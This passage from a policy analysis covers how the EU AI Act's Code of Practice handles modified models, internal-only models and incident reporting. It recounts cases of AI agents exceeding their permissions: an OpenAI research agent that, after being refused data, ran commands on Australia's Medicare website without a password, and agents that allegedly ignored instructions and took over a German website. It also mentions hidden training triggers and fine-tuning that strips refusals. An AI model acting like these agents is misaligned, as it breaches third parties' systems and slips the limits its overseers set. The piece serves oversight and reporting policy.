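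Defenders of open release can reply that a new open model adds little danger if people can already download a stronger one. The Code's rules on theft follow this reasoning. A provider need not apply the Code's security measures to a model less capable than one already available for download, but the Code contains no similar blanket exemption from risk assessment.

### When another company changes the model

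A company that retrains somebody else's model can become a provider itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Heron that would be more than 10^25 FLOP, so very few companies would become providers this way. Yet a tiny amount of training can remove a model's refusals. A company that does this while staying below the threshold has no duty under Article 55 to assess the result. The original provider has to allow for such changes in its own assessment.

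A company above the line must explain in a Model Report how the model was developed, including its training method and data, even though somebody else did most of the training. If it has the weights, it can at least test the model before and after its own changes. If the original solves 42 of 100 biology tasks and the modified version solves 47, for example, the company knows roughly how much its own training added. But without records of the original training, it does not know whether the original solved some of the 42 from memory, or whether somebody planted a hidden trigger in the training data.

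The Code encourages providers to cooperate with companies that modify their models and to share information under agreements, but it does not specify what they must share. The original provider may be a competitor or may no longer exist. The company that modified the model then has to describe what information is missing and allow a wider safety margin. If it still cannot show that the risks are acceptable, it is not allowed to release the model, even if its own changes were harmless.

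### Models that never leave the company

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI, in its technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model it used only internally. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the AI Act, and considers this especially important when companies use AI systems to create new versions of those systems.

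Other lawyers read the Act more narrowly and think its research exemption covers testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Code is clearer. Its signatories commit to deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed with its development or use, and the glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself.

Even if the law covers internal models, its main deadlines depend on a model's release, and post-market monitoring starts only then. If Heron's successor is ready in November and goes on sale in March, the company's engineers could use it for four months to write code and run experiments before the AI Office receives a report on it. If the model never goes on sale, the AI Office may never receive one.

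A company can fill much of this gap itself. Heron's company could make the first day of staff use a trigger point in its Framework and do the full assessment then. This would add little work if the company planned to release the model anyway, since it would otherwise do most of the same work a few months later.

### When an incident counts as serious

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since adopted such rules. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The first report can leave out the root cause, and under the Code, reporting is not an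 admission of wrongdoing.

It is less clear which incidents providers have to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment, as well as breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). It does not mention break-ins to computer systems, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that it arguably leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report that attack, but that providers may not have to report future incidents.

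OpenAI's reporting of incidents has varied. It told the AI Office about Hugging Face. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), it also sent a report about an incident in May in which thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

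American law leaves a similar gap. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition in California's law, or the nearly identical definitions that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027.

Companies also need a procedure for reporting serious incidents. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for this at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal response plans and staff on call. Z.ai said that it had a named incident commander, had held a live drill and could restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours.

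### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

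| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

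OpenAI documented the breach only after 54 days, which shows how hard detection can be. The company found the incident by searching back through what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. Suppose a billion runs contain ten break-ins, and an automatic search wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000. Staff would have to check 10,000 false alarms to find the ten real cases, which at ten minutes each would take one person about a year. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, as a company might with its customers' conversations, the search would have found nothing. Monitoring agents while they work would help more, because it could stop a break-in before it succeeds.

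The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew about the breach but waited to finish its internal investigation before disclosing it, and has since admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, as Fischer and Presta report. The Code's staged reports are meant to prevent this kind of delay. If the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach had applied, OpenAI would have had to send a first report by 17 August and add the missing facts later. It might have argued that a breach without patient data was not serious.

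The Code would not have ensured that Services Australia heard about the incident either. A provider must report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but the Code does not require it to notify the organisation attacked by its model. That organisation is usually the one that can fix the weakness, so a provider should warn it without waiting to learn whether the law treats the incident as serious.

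The warning also has to reach the right people. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anybody at the agency saw the message. On 28 September the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which acknowledged unauthorised access to Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat. A list of government security contacts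 who answer at any hour would be among the cheapest measures a provider could adopt.
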